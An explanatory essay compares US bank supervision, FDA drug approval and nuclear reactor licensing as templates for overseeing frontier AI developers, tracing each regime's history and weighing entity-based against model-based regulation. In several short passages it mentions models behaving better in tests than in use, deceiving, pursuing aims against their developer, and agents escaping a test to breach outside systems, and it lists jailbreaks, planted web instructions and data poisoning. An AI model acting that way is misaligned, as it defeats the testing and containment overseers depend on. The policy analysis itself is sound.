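# Bank supervision, drug approval and nuclear licensing as models for overseeing frontier AI

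## Three forms of oversight and how AI models are built and changed

In the United States, federal agencies oversee banks, medicines and nuclear reactors in different ways. Bank supervisors monitor a bank from the inside for as long as it exists. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines each new medicine and forbids its sale until the agency has accepted the test results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor in stages and then keeps inspectors at the plant. In the debate over AI, people have proposed all three as patterns for overseeing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the few companies that develop them. The proposals respond to worries that such a model might, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Both examples come from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and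 colleagues, 2023), an early proposal by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

### Banks, medicines and reactors

Three federal agencies and the states share the supervision of American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state banks. Every bank needs a charter to open, and almost every bank that takes deposits from the public also needs FDIC insurance. But the charter is a small part of the regime, which grew out of a long series of banking panics. Smaller banks receive periodic examinations, while the largest have permanent teams of examiners. In *شركات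 الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, an article urging similar treatment for AI companies, Chris Hughes describes how these teams meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. He says they judge how competently the leadership manages risk, rather than just checking paperwork, and can compel a bank to correct the problems they find. The legal standard, "safety and soundness", is open-ended, so an examiner may object to a practice that no specific rule forbids. This continuing oversight of a firm's soundness is usually called prudential supervision.

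The FDA's oversight is organized around individual products. A company tests a new molecule on animals and then applies for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in patients. The company then submits a very large dossier, and the agency decides whether the drug is safe enough for its stated use and whether the dossier contains "substantial evidence" that it works, a standard Congress adopted after the thalidomide disaster. The company cannot lawfully sell the drug without approval. As Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?*, the agency's work continues after approval: it inspects factories, collects reports of harm to patients, often requires further trials, revises labels and can take a drug off the market.

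Congress created the NRC in 1974, amid controversy over an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A company that wants to run a power reactor has traditionally needed one permit to build the plant and a later licence to operate it. It can now apply for a combined licence instead, but before the operator loads fuel, the NRC must still confirm that the finished plant meets the licence's conditions. Either way, the agency must have "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. The licence sets detailed technical conditions, and an operator must apply for an amendment to depart from them. The NRC stations resident inspectors, who are government employees, at each operating plant and periodically sends specialist teams to join them.

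### Rules, licences, approvals and supervision

Participants in the AI debate often use "licensing" for any requirement of government permission, which hides differences that matter later. A rule is a general requirement that binds every firm in a class, with no official decision about the individual firm. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). It does not require them to get anyone's consent before releasing a model.

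A licence permits a particular firm or installation to carry on an activity, usually on conditions, and the agency that grants it can suspend or revoke it. A bank charter is a licence in this sense. An approval is narrower, because it covers one product or step and rests on evidence about that product or step. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it does something further, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report certain test results but gave no official the power to refuse a release, so it did not meet this definition. A reactor's operating licence is both a licence and an approval, because the NRC examines the safety analysis of that specific plant before granting it.

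Unlike all of these, supervision has no single moment of decision. For example, a rule can set a minimum ratio of capital (the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses) to assets. A supervisor can notice that a bank satisfying the ratio has made most of its loans to office buildings in one city, and press it to hold more capital or lend elsewhere. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats extensive rights to information, monitoring without fixed intervals, and expertise in the particular institution as the essential features of supervision, and physical presence as optional. It calls the image of supervisors stationed on site, which it associates with the NRC's resident inspectors, "somewhat misleading".

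The choice between rules and supervision is partly about how specific the law should be. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare precise requirements (evaluate models under a named protocol) with broad principles (make systems safe and secure). Precise rules give firms certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce, because someone has to judge what they require in each case. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards rules over time. Their case depends on the disputable assumption that regulators with limited expertise and information are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept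 that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer a more rules-heavy approach.

### The life of a frontier model

All these instruments are awkward to apply to a frontier model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The model's capabilities can change during most stages of its life, and its risks can change even when its weights stay the same.

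The developer begins with pre-training. It feeds the model a very large amount of text, often with images and other material, and a training program adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This training produces broad abilities, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous ones may arise without the developer predicting or even noticing them.

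In post-training, which follows pre-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, which shapes how the model responds and which requests it refuses. For some years most observers regarded this as a light finishing stage and put roughly 99 per cent of training computation in pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how that changed in September 2024 with o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. By mid-2025 industry observers estimated that post-training took 10 to 20 per cent of training computation, and many expected the share to grow. Post-training can therefore add capability as well as shape behaviour,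 and the amount of computation used to train a model is a poorer guide to its power than it once was.

Testing gives people information about a model without changing its weights. Developers and outside experts measure dangerous capabilities, and "red teams" try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues want the results to determine whether a developer releases a model without restrictions, with safeguards, or not at all. But Carpenter and Ezell observe that red teams tend to examine scenarios that people have already imagined. Training may also produce a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

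A developer may put a model to work internally well before releasing it to customers. The paper *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* defines internal deployment as the use of systems in a laboratory's own research, testing and production workflows, as distinct from products released outside. This use can raise the risk even if the model gains no new capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and another whose model has aims at odds with the company's and helps build its successors or monitor the company's cybersecurity. Hughes points to real incidents in the summer of 2026, in which lapses of control at AI laboratories affected systems wholly outside them. Theft is also a risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug can sit on the shelf with little risk that someone will seize it and put it to other uses. A thief who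 copies a model's weights, however, has the whole product.

A developer usually releases a model by running it on servers it controls and giving customers access through a chatbot or a programming interface. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer can still monitor use, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the service. But very large numbers of people can now look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request that gets around the safeguards, and somebody may find one months after the tests ended. The same weights can also be more or less capable depending on a setting, because models like o1 perform better on many tasks when the operator lets them use more computation before answering.

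A developer or customer can also connect a model to a web browser, a code interpreter or other models. This is known as scaffolding, and it turns a system that answers questions into one that acts. Web access also lets a stranger plant instructions on a page for the model to read and follow. Dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a case that no test of a single model would catch, in which a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge works with a weaker model that has it.

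A model can change after its release. The developer retrains it or changes its safeguards, and some customers fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on their own data. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a problem of definition, since an agency that approves models before release has to know when a modified model counts as a new one. The agency also has to know whether evidence of harm from one version applies to the next. Drug regulators can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule.

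Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the model, fine-tune it or train away its refusals. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, and an improved version reaches only those who choose to install it.

### How the comparisons entered the AI debate

The drug comparison became prominent in 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, told a congressional hearing that he wanted an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale deployment. Carpenter and Ezell list proposals from the same period that would have required licences for developing models, deploying them or operating large data centres, and note that libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea. Supervision was also discussed early on. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that compliance could be secured through a supervisory authority with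 power to penalise developers, or through a licence for deployment and perhaps for development.

The argument for regulating AI developers like financial firms came later. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that the law should cover the large developer as a whole, because a bank's internal failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a drug already on the market rarely becomes riskier because of its maker's actions. In May 2026 two professors at the Wharton business school called bank supervision "the best framework" for the leading AI laboratories. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes them at length and replies that examiners missed elementary errors at Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, three banks that collapsed in 2023. By September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was promising outside experts desks, badges and nearly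 full access to his company, and citing bank supervision as the precedent for making such access official.

A related proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the brokerage industry regulates itself under federal supervision. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) writes that he proposed a similar body for AI in April and that Google and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came to support the idea within months. Unlike bank supervisors, the staff of such a body do not work for the government.

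Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was still using the FDA comparison in spring 2026, when he described a planned executive order. The leaked draft was entirely voluntary for developers and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order President Trump signed in June asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models and also creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Neither text is approval regulation as defined above. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of October 2026, which is not yet a bill, would go much further. It combines charters modelled on those of national banks with federal approval of high-risk systems before release, according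 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### Seven questions for any regime

Anyone designing an oversight regime, whether for banks or language models, has to settle the same seven questions. The table outlines the American answers.

| Question | Banks (Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC) | Drugs (FDA) | Reactors (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
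| What does the regime cover? | The firm, often with its parent company | Each drug, for each stated use | Each plant and its operator |
| What permission does the firm need? | A charter and, almost always, deposit insurance | Leave to begin human trials, then approval before sale | A construction permit and an operating licence, or one combined licence |
| What must the firm prove? | Sufficient capital, fit management and a workable plan; afterwards, safety and soundness | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, and safety for the stated use | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection of the public |
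| Who watches afterwards? | Examiners, permanently assigned at the largest banks | FDA staff, through inspections, reports of harm and further trials | Resident inspectors and visiting specialists |
| What happens on a change? | Mergers and some new activities need consent; most new products do not | Major changes wait for approval; the company simply reports minor ones | The operator makes minor changes alone; others need a licence amendment |
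| What is public? | Financial reports, but not ratings or examination reports | Labels and much of the agency's review, but not trade secrets | Most licensing papers and inspection reports, but not security details |
| What may the agency order? | Correction of practices, limits on business, fines, removal of managers | Label changes, further studies, withdrawal of approval | Repairs, shutdown, fines, suspension or loss of the licence |

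All three forms of oversight require permission to start and continue with monitoring afterwards, so "licensing" and "supervision" differ only in degree. Banks are overseen mostly after entry. Carpenter and Ezell write that regulators receive hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter. Examiners may work with a bank for decades after it obtains its charter. Drug oversight is heaviest before sale, chiefly through the years of trials that companies carry out because they could otherwise be refused approval. Oversight after approval is weaker. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research. Nuclear reactors carry heavy obligations at both stages, with a long review before operation and government inspectors on site for as long as the plant runs.

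## How banking panics, thalidomide and the nuclear controversy shaped each regime

Disasters roughly explain when Congress passed new regulation, but they explain less about what it enacted, because much of the content came from older bills, officials' existing habits, or disputes in which nobody had been hurt. People who want a new agency for AI often tell the history of regulation as a series of disasters, each followed by a law. Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, tells the FDA's history this way in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* and credits public scandal with turning science into policy.

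### Banks: from paper money to deposit insurance

Before the Civil War, individual banks issued much of America's paper money as notes they promised to redeem in gold or silver. The notes varied in quality, and by 1862 the federal government urgently needed money for the war. Under the National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864, a bank could obtain a federal charter and issue notes if it deposited government bonds with the Treasury to back them. The Acts also created the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, and a corps of examiners. Congress told these examiners little about their job, as Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) point out in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*. The Comptroller could appoint them whenever he thought it necessary, and early Comptrollers turned this permission into a permanent system.

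The examiners soon began to look at more than the currency. Government bonds already secured the notes, so there was little about them left to check, but a bank could still ruin itself by lending badly. Comptroller Hiland Hulburd argued in 1869 that nobody could protect the notes without also restraining the lending. In their reports from the period, examiners assessed the president's character, the cashier's competence, the loans, the office building and the safe. In the early 1870s a New York banking magazine protested that the law had not created the office of bank examiner.

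The examiners could criticise almost anything but had little power to force banks to change. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* explains that the Comptroller's legal sanction was to close a bank, which he could do only if it had broken the statute. Because closing a bank could cut off the credit that local businesses relied on, he often tolerated violations. A banker who was reckless within the law could ignore him.

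The Comptroller was equally helpless in a panic. A bank lends its depositors' money for months or years but promises to repay them on demand, so even a sound bank can fail if they all want their money back at once. In the panic of 1873, the Comptroller had no money to lend to such banks. The New York Clearing House, an association of private banks, pooled its members' reserves instead, but it refused to in later panics. Meanwhile, the public held more and more of its money as deposits, which had no bonds securing them. Conti-Brown and Vanatta give the ratio of deposits to circulating currency as about 1.7 to 1 in 1867, 5 to 1 in 1890 and more than 10 to 1 in 1914.

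After the panic of 1907, Comptroller Lawrence Murray asked Congress for real powers so he would no longer be a "common scold". In 1913 Congress created the Federal Reserve, which could lend to banks against good assets and had its own examiners. Congress also kept the Comptroller and began paying his examiners a salary instead of a fee for each examination.

The new system did not prevent the next wave of failures. Banks were already failing at 52 a month in 1925, most of them in small farming towns, and the pace quickened after 1930. Supervisors knew how weak many banks were but kept them open because they feared the consequences of closing them. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. The Comptroller and the Federal Reserve pooled their information to decide which could reopen, and the public treated their decisions as close to a government guarantee. Congress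 made part of that guarantee permanent by creating the FDIC, which at first insured each depositor for up to $2,500. Congress also ended the rule that made shareholders in national banks pay a second time, up to the value of their shares, when a bank failed.

Because the government now insured deposits, it had its own financial reason to examine banks. But the FDIC's only original sanction, ending a bank's insurance, was as drastic as the Comptroller's. The *Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966* gave examiners legal responses between a reprimand and closure. It let the agencies remove officers in certain cases and order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Under the Act's provisions for savings associations, for example, the agency serves a notice of charges, holds a hearing (normally in private) 30 to 60 days later, and may then order the firm to stop the practice and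 repair the damage. If the practice threatens to make the firm insolvent, a temporary order takes effect at once. Removing an officer for misconduct at his own firm required evidence of personal dishonesty, so incompetence was not enough. Congress widened the removal power in 1978 and added fines.

### Drugs: from objection to approval

A 1906 law required drug companies to label their products honestly, but not to test them. Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. The company had made it by dissolving sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained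 alcohol.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the application took effect automatically and the company could start selling. The Act did not require evidence that the drug worked.

In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer in her first month at the FDA, thought the evidence of safety inadequate, and reports of nerve damage in long-term users added to her doubts. Each time she told the company that its application was incomplete, the 60-day review period started again. Javorsky describes dozens of visits from the company and complaints that Kelsey was a bureaucratic nitpicker. In 1961 European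 doctors connected the drug with severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children. The application never took effect, but the company had already sent tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely organised trials, and some pregnant patients took them.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was losing ground in Congress when newspapers took up Kelsey's story in the summer of 1962. The amendments Congress passed that October barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Previously, the FDA's silence had counted as permission. Companies also had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. Other provisions covered factory standards, reports of side effects, and the consent of people in trials.

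Of all these changes, the rules on trials were most closely connected to thalidomide, since American patients had received the drug through trials that nobody properly supervised. The requirement to prove effectiveness had much less to do with it, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and the harm came from its other effects. Kefauver proposed that requirement because he thought patients were paying high prices for drugs that did little good, but it became law because of the thalidomide disaster.

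### Reactors: separating the regulator from the promoter

The nuclear regime differs in that most of it took shape before any serious accident at an American commercial reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, which needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. These two tasks soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's own advisory committee doubted that there was enough evidence that a proposed experimental reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and initially kept the committee's report from the public. A trade union sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, reasoning that the AEC could settle the remaining safety questions before it allowed the plant to operate.

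Ten years later the AEC lost a more important case. A new environmental law required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC's rules minimised this duty. For instance, its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone raised them at the hearing. Opponents of a plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland challenged the rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), a federal appeals court held that the AEC had made a mockery of the law and had to examine the issues itself. Licensing nearly stopped for about 18 months while the agency rewrote its procedures. Environmental review has been part of reactor licensing ever since.

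During the same period, a technical dispute damaged the AEC's credibility on safety. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water escapes and the fuel can overheat and melt even after the chain reaction has stopped. An emergency core cooling system is meant to prevent this by quickly pumping in fresh water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated core. The AEC issued interim standards, and critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists forced it to defend them at public hearings. The hearings began in January 1972 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Some of the AEC's own experts testified that the calculations behind the standards were unreliable. The final rule lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees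 Fahrenheit.

By then few people in Congress still defended the combination of promotion and regulation. The 1973 oil embargo added another reason to split the AEC, because the government wanted a single agency for energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, gave its research and promotional work to a new energy agency, and gave licensing and safety to the NRC. The NRC inherited the licensing sequence and most of the AEC's safety rules.

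In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a misleading control-room indicator. They thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started as designed. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped from the plant. Operators at an Ohio plant had made a similar mistake in 1977 and recovered in time, but nobody had passed the lesson to Three Mile Island. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC had concentrated on equipment and large pipe breaks and had neglected small leaks and the people running the plants. The NRC then tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans, and extended its new programme of resident inspectors to every site.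 The industry set up its own inspection body, but the licensing structure hardly changed.

The United States already had two-stage licensing, environmental review, cooling standards and a separate nuclear regulator before the accident at Three Mile Island. That accident and later ones like Chernobyl in 1986 therefore cannot explain the basic American design, though Javorsky writes that regulators imposed excessively strict rules on nuclear power after such accidents.

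### How far disasters fixed the three forms

Legislators seldom started from nothing after a disaster. *The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, an article Randall wrote in the 1960s as the corporation's chairman, traces federal bills to guarantee deposits back to 1886, nearly half a century before one passed. Eight states set up their own schemes between 1907 and 1917. These worked badly, partly because a single state was too small a base for the insurance, but the designers of the federal scheme could learn from them. Kefauver's bill was also in Congress before the thalidomide story broke. The clearest counterexample is the 1938 Act. Earlier versions of the bill had concentrated on labelling, advertising and adulterated products, and the elixir deaths led legislators to add the requirement to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

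Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has questioned the standard account of 1962. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, he argues that agency officials had built much of the modern system before Congress wrote it into law. During the 1950s, reviewers already held up applications with weak evidence of benefit, reasoning that nobody can decide whether a drug's side effects are acceptable without knowing what good it does. They also had informal expectations about how companies should test drugs, many of which the FDA turned into regulations after 1962. Kelsey's conduct supports his argument, since she kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 Act with methods her colleagues already used.

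The 1962 amendments confirmed existing practice, as Carpenter argues, but they were not redundant. Before they passed, Kelsey had to keep finding reasons to restart the review period, and a more compliant reviewer could have let it expire. After 1962 the FDA also reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 and eventually judged roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Reviewers in the 1950s may have cared about effectiveness, but they plainly had not enforced it consistently.

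Conti-Brown and Vanatta explain the development of bank supervision through what political scientists call institutional layering, in which a legislature adds new rules or agencies to old ones and so changes how the old ones work. Layering is why banks have three federal supervisors with different reasons for watching them. The Comptroller enforces the terms of the charters he grants, the Federal Reserve's supervision developed to protect the money it lends, and the FDIC protects its insurance fund. Reformers have tried to merge the three agencies almost continuously since the New Deal. Natalucci (2025), reviewing the two historians' work for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, contrasts this "incremental adaptation" with deliberate design.

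Layering is compatible with Randall's view that the structure evolved "largely in response to crisis situations", since a crisis often explains when Congress added a layer. But crises do not explain everything in the layers. Examiners gained their wide discretion from vague wording in 1864 and decades of use, and the 1966 sanctions came after two decades in which, by Randall's account, bank failures had fallen sharply. A crisis may also add no layer. Tarullo observes that after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, almost everyone blamed supervision, but nobody could agree on a remedy.

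The three agencies also fared very differently after things went wrong. In Conti-Brown and Vanatta's summary of Carpenter's theory, the FDA gained power because its good performance built a reputation that persuaded Congress to grant it more independence. Bank supervisors received more discretion even after they had failed. The two historians suggest that Congress uses supervisors to absorb risks that it cannot or will not settle by law. Congress abolished the AEC after it lost the public's confidence, even though no catastrophe had occurred. So a disaster does not reliably strengthen the existing regulator, and whether officials were seen to give the right warning beforehand may matter a good deal.

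### What the first serious AI accident might leave behind

Three Mile Island shows how an agency can prepare for the wrong event. The AEC and its critics had argued for almost two years about a large pipe break, and the resulting standards were demanding. But the accident began with a stuck valve and a misleading light. Drug law has a similar bias. The 1938 Act dealt with poisonous ingredients but not with ineffective drugs. Javorsky, who admires the FDA, thinks its reviewers have grown too cautious because a bad approval brings political trouble. Kelsey became a national hero for withholding approval of thalidomide, and an official who approved a useful drug a year early would be unlikely to receive the same honour.

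If the first AI disaster that prompts Congress to act is a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, the obvious response is to make developers test models for biological knowledge before release, in a system resembling drug approval. That would do little about a developer that uses a dangerous model internally and never sells it. If the disaster instead begins inside a company, as the July 2026 breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, legislators are more likely to think of containment and of inspectors with access to the laboratory, and might neglect the misuse of released models. Harm that accumulates slowly, without a single newsworthy event, might produce no statute. These are guesses based on the history of three American regimes, but they give a reason to debate the range of possible harms before one of them dominates the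 discussion.

The proposals available at the time will matter too. A Congress in a hurry would probably turn to a bill already drafted, as it did with Kefauver's. Bank-style charters, pre-release approval and industry self-regulation are all being discussed, and the one with a finished bill may have an advantage even if another would suit the accident better.

One possible safeguard is to give an agency a broad mandate. Bank examiners moved from banknotes to loans and deposits without a new statute because the old one barely specified what they should examine. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives a related reason for caution about copying drug approval. It argues that FDA-style review suits particular applications of AI better than the general-purpose models underneath them, because nobody can list all of a general model's possible harms in advance to test for them.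 For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators treat system-wide risks. But a broad mandate does not ensure that officials will act on the problems they find. In the years before 1933, bank supervisors had ample discretion to act on banks they knew were weak, and they mostly used it to keep those banks open.

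## Regulating the firm or regulating the model

A statute that gives an agency power over an industry has to specify what that power applies to. American law made a different choice for medicines, reactors and banks, and each choice affects which dangers officials can notice.

### What drug, reactor and bank rules attach to

An FDA approval covers one drug for the uses on its label. To market an approved arthritis drug for asthma as well, the maker needs new evidence and another approval, even though the molecule is the same. The FDA inspects the company's factories because they make approved products, but it has no general mandate to assess the company's management.

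A reactor licence ties a particular operator to a particular plant. The people at the controls also need individual licences, and a company that buys the plant needs the NRC's consent to take over the licence. The law restricts running a reactor, whether or not anyone buys its electricity, so universities need licences even for small research reactors that generate none.

Bank law covers both the company and whoever controls it. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a firm that holds at least 25 per cent of any class of a bank's voting shares controls the bank and comes under Federal Reserve supervision. The Federal Reserve can also find that a firm with a smaller holding controls the bank. Federal law sets stricter standards for the largest groups, which it identifies mainly by their total assets. A bank can usually introduce a new kind of loan without changing who is supervised or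 which standards apply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the contrast between drug and bank regulation to the pace of change. Drug development is slow and looks much the same from year to year, so a law can safely regulate the product. Financial products change quickly and differ from firm to firm, so legislators have tended to regulate the institution. They argue that frontier AI is more like finance. They favour entity-based regulation, which covers a firm because of features such as its spending and governs its conduct as a whole. The main alternative is model-based regulation, in which features of a particular model trigger the rules.

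They also reject regulating only the uses of AI. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems affecting people's access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. Read literally, it might have required an assessment from an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Meanwhile, a user can do little about a model that learned to deceive during training.

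### Training computation as a stand-in for danger

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the most prominent American attempt at a model-based law. It would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same figure.

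Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops in 2023, observe that training computation is fairly easy to define and verify. For a given type of model, it also correlates closely with capability. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high computation threshold exempts small developers. A company can also estimate the total before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply.

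*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. SB 1047's drafting history shows how a computation threshold can miss capable models and catch ordinary ones. In May 2024 the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, which would have included efficient models that needed less computation. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a minimum cost of $100 million, which would have protected developers of ordinary models as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure.

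Ball and Ramakrishnan's first premise is that this proxy is already failing. Their main evidence is OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released the month SB 1047 was vetoed. It was strong in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation such a model uses while answering.

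Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used for generating artificial training data, for training runs that failed and had to restart, or for experimental techniques that produced no gain. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, and a model might then fall under the law in only one of them. Companies would also have a reason to prefer whichever answer kept them below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the rule requiring American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large sums into smaller ones.

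One obvious remedy, writing the dangerous capabilities themselves into the law, would be hard to apply because experts disagree about how to measure them, and because they may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous capability made a developer subject to regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look for one.

The evidence is stronger against relying on one fixed computation threshold than against using computation at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful new models to exceed any threshold set today, so the danger of missing them should shrink. But a threshold that once covered only the leading models will come to cover many unremarkable ones. And although o1-mini fell outside SB 1047's definition, regulators would have had little trouble finding OpenAI, the company that made it.

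### Dangers in the developer's conduct

The second premise is that some dangers are not properties of any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such things. Several models may also be dangerous only in combination. A law could try to regulate the most sensitive training methods directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that describing them precisely enough to do so might reveal them.

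This premise is hard to dispute, but it leaves open who would judge a particular model. Under approval regulation, an official must do so. A company could have an excellent risk department, honest reports and secure buildings, and still release a model that helps people make weapons. A regulator who examined only the company's procedures might miss that danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that duties on the firm can include duties about its models. For instance, the law could require a developer to report regularly on any major new capability in the models it is training, storing or deploying, and to report between those dates any decision likely to add substantial risk. Regulators would then also not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one. These reporting duties would not, however, oblige any official to reach a verdict. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the law should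 do so, since they consider their structure compatible with anything from publication duties to licences and continuous inspection like the NRC's. The objection would therefore apply to a statute that adopted only the lightest version of their proposal, but it does not defeat the proposal itself.

Their third premise is that a developer resembles a bank, whose internal failure can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can indeed weaken a safeguard or install a bad update for every customer at once. But most of the attacks they list to illustrate the danger come from outside the company: jailbreaks, hostile instructions planted on web pages, and poisoned training data that makes a model malfunction later. These attacks show that someone has to keep monitoring a released model, but they support firm-wide regulation only to the extent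 that the developer is the one able to detect them and respond.

A developer that publishes a model's weights largely loses control of the model. A regulator can impose a duty on the firm that governs the decision to publish, but if it supervises only the developer, it has little influence over the model afterwards, as with a drug that has left the factory.

### A trigger of $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft a sample definition for an entity-based law. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The threshold is illustrative, and they suggest that legislators could instead count only spending on computation or combine several tests. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, and think generalist legislators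 will find a research budget easier to understand than a training technique. A high threshold would also focus a small agency's limited expertise on perhaps five to ten American firms.

Spending is also only a rough proxy for capability. Lawyers could argue about whether a research budget includes chips used partly to serve customers, or the salaries of people who spend half their time on safety, much as engineers argue about operations. A clever laboratory might also reach the frontier for $900 million. The best defence of a spending trigger is that less depends on its accuracy. It selects firms for attention, and a regulator can then find out how dangerous their models are, whereas a computation threshold in a purely model-based law decides which models get any attention at all.

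A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none exceeds the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and agencies already have ways to look through such arrangements, including the control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry.

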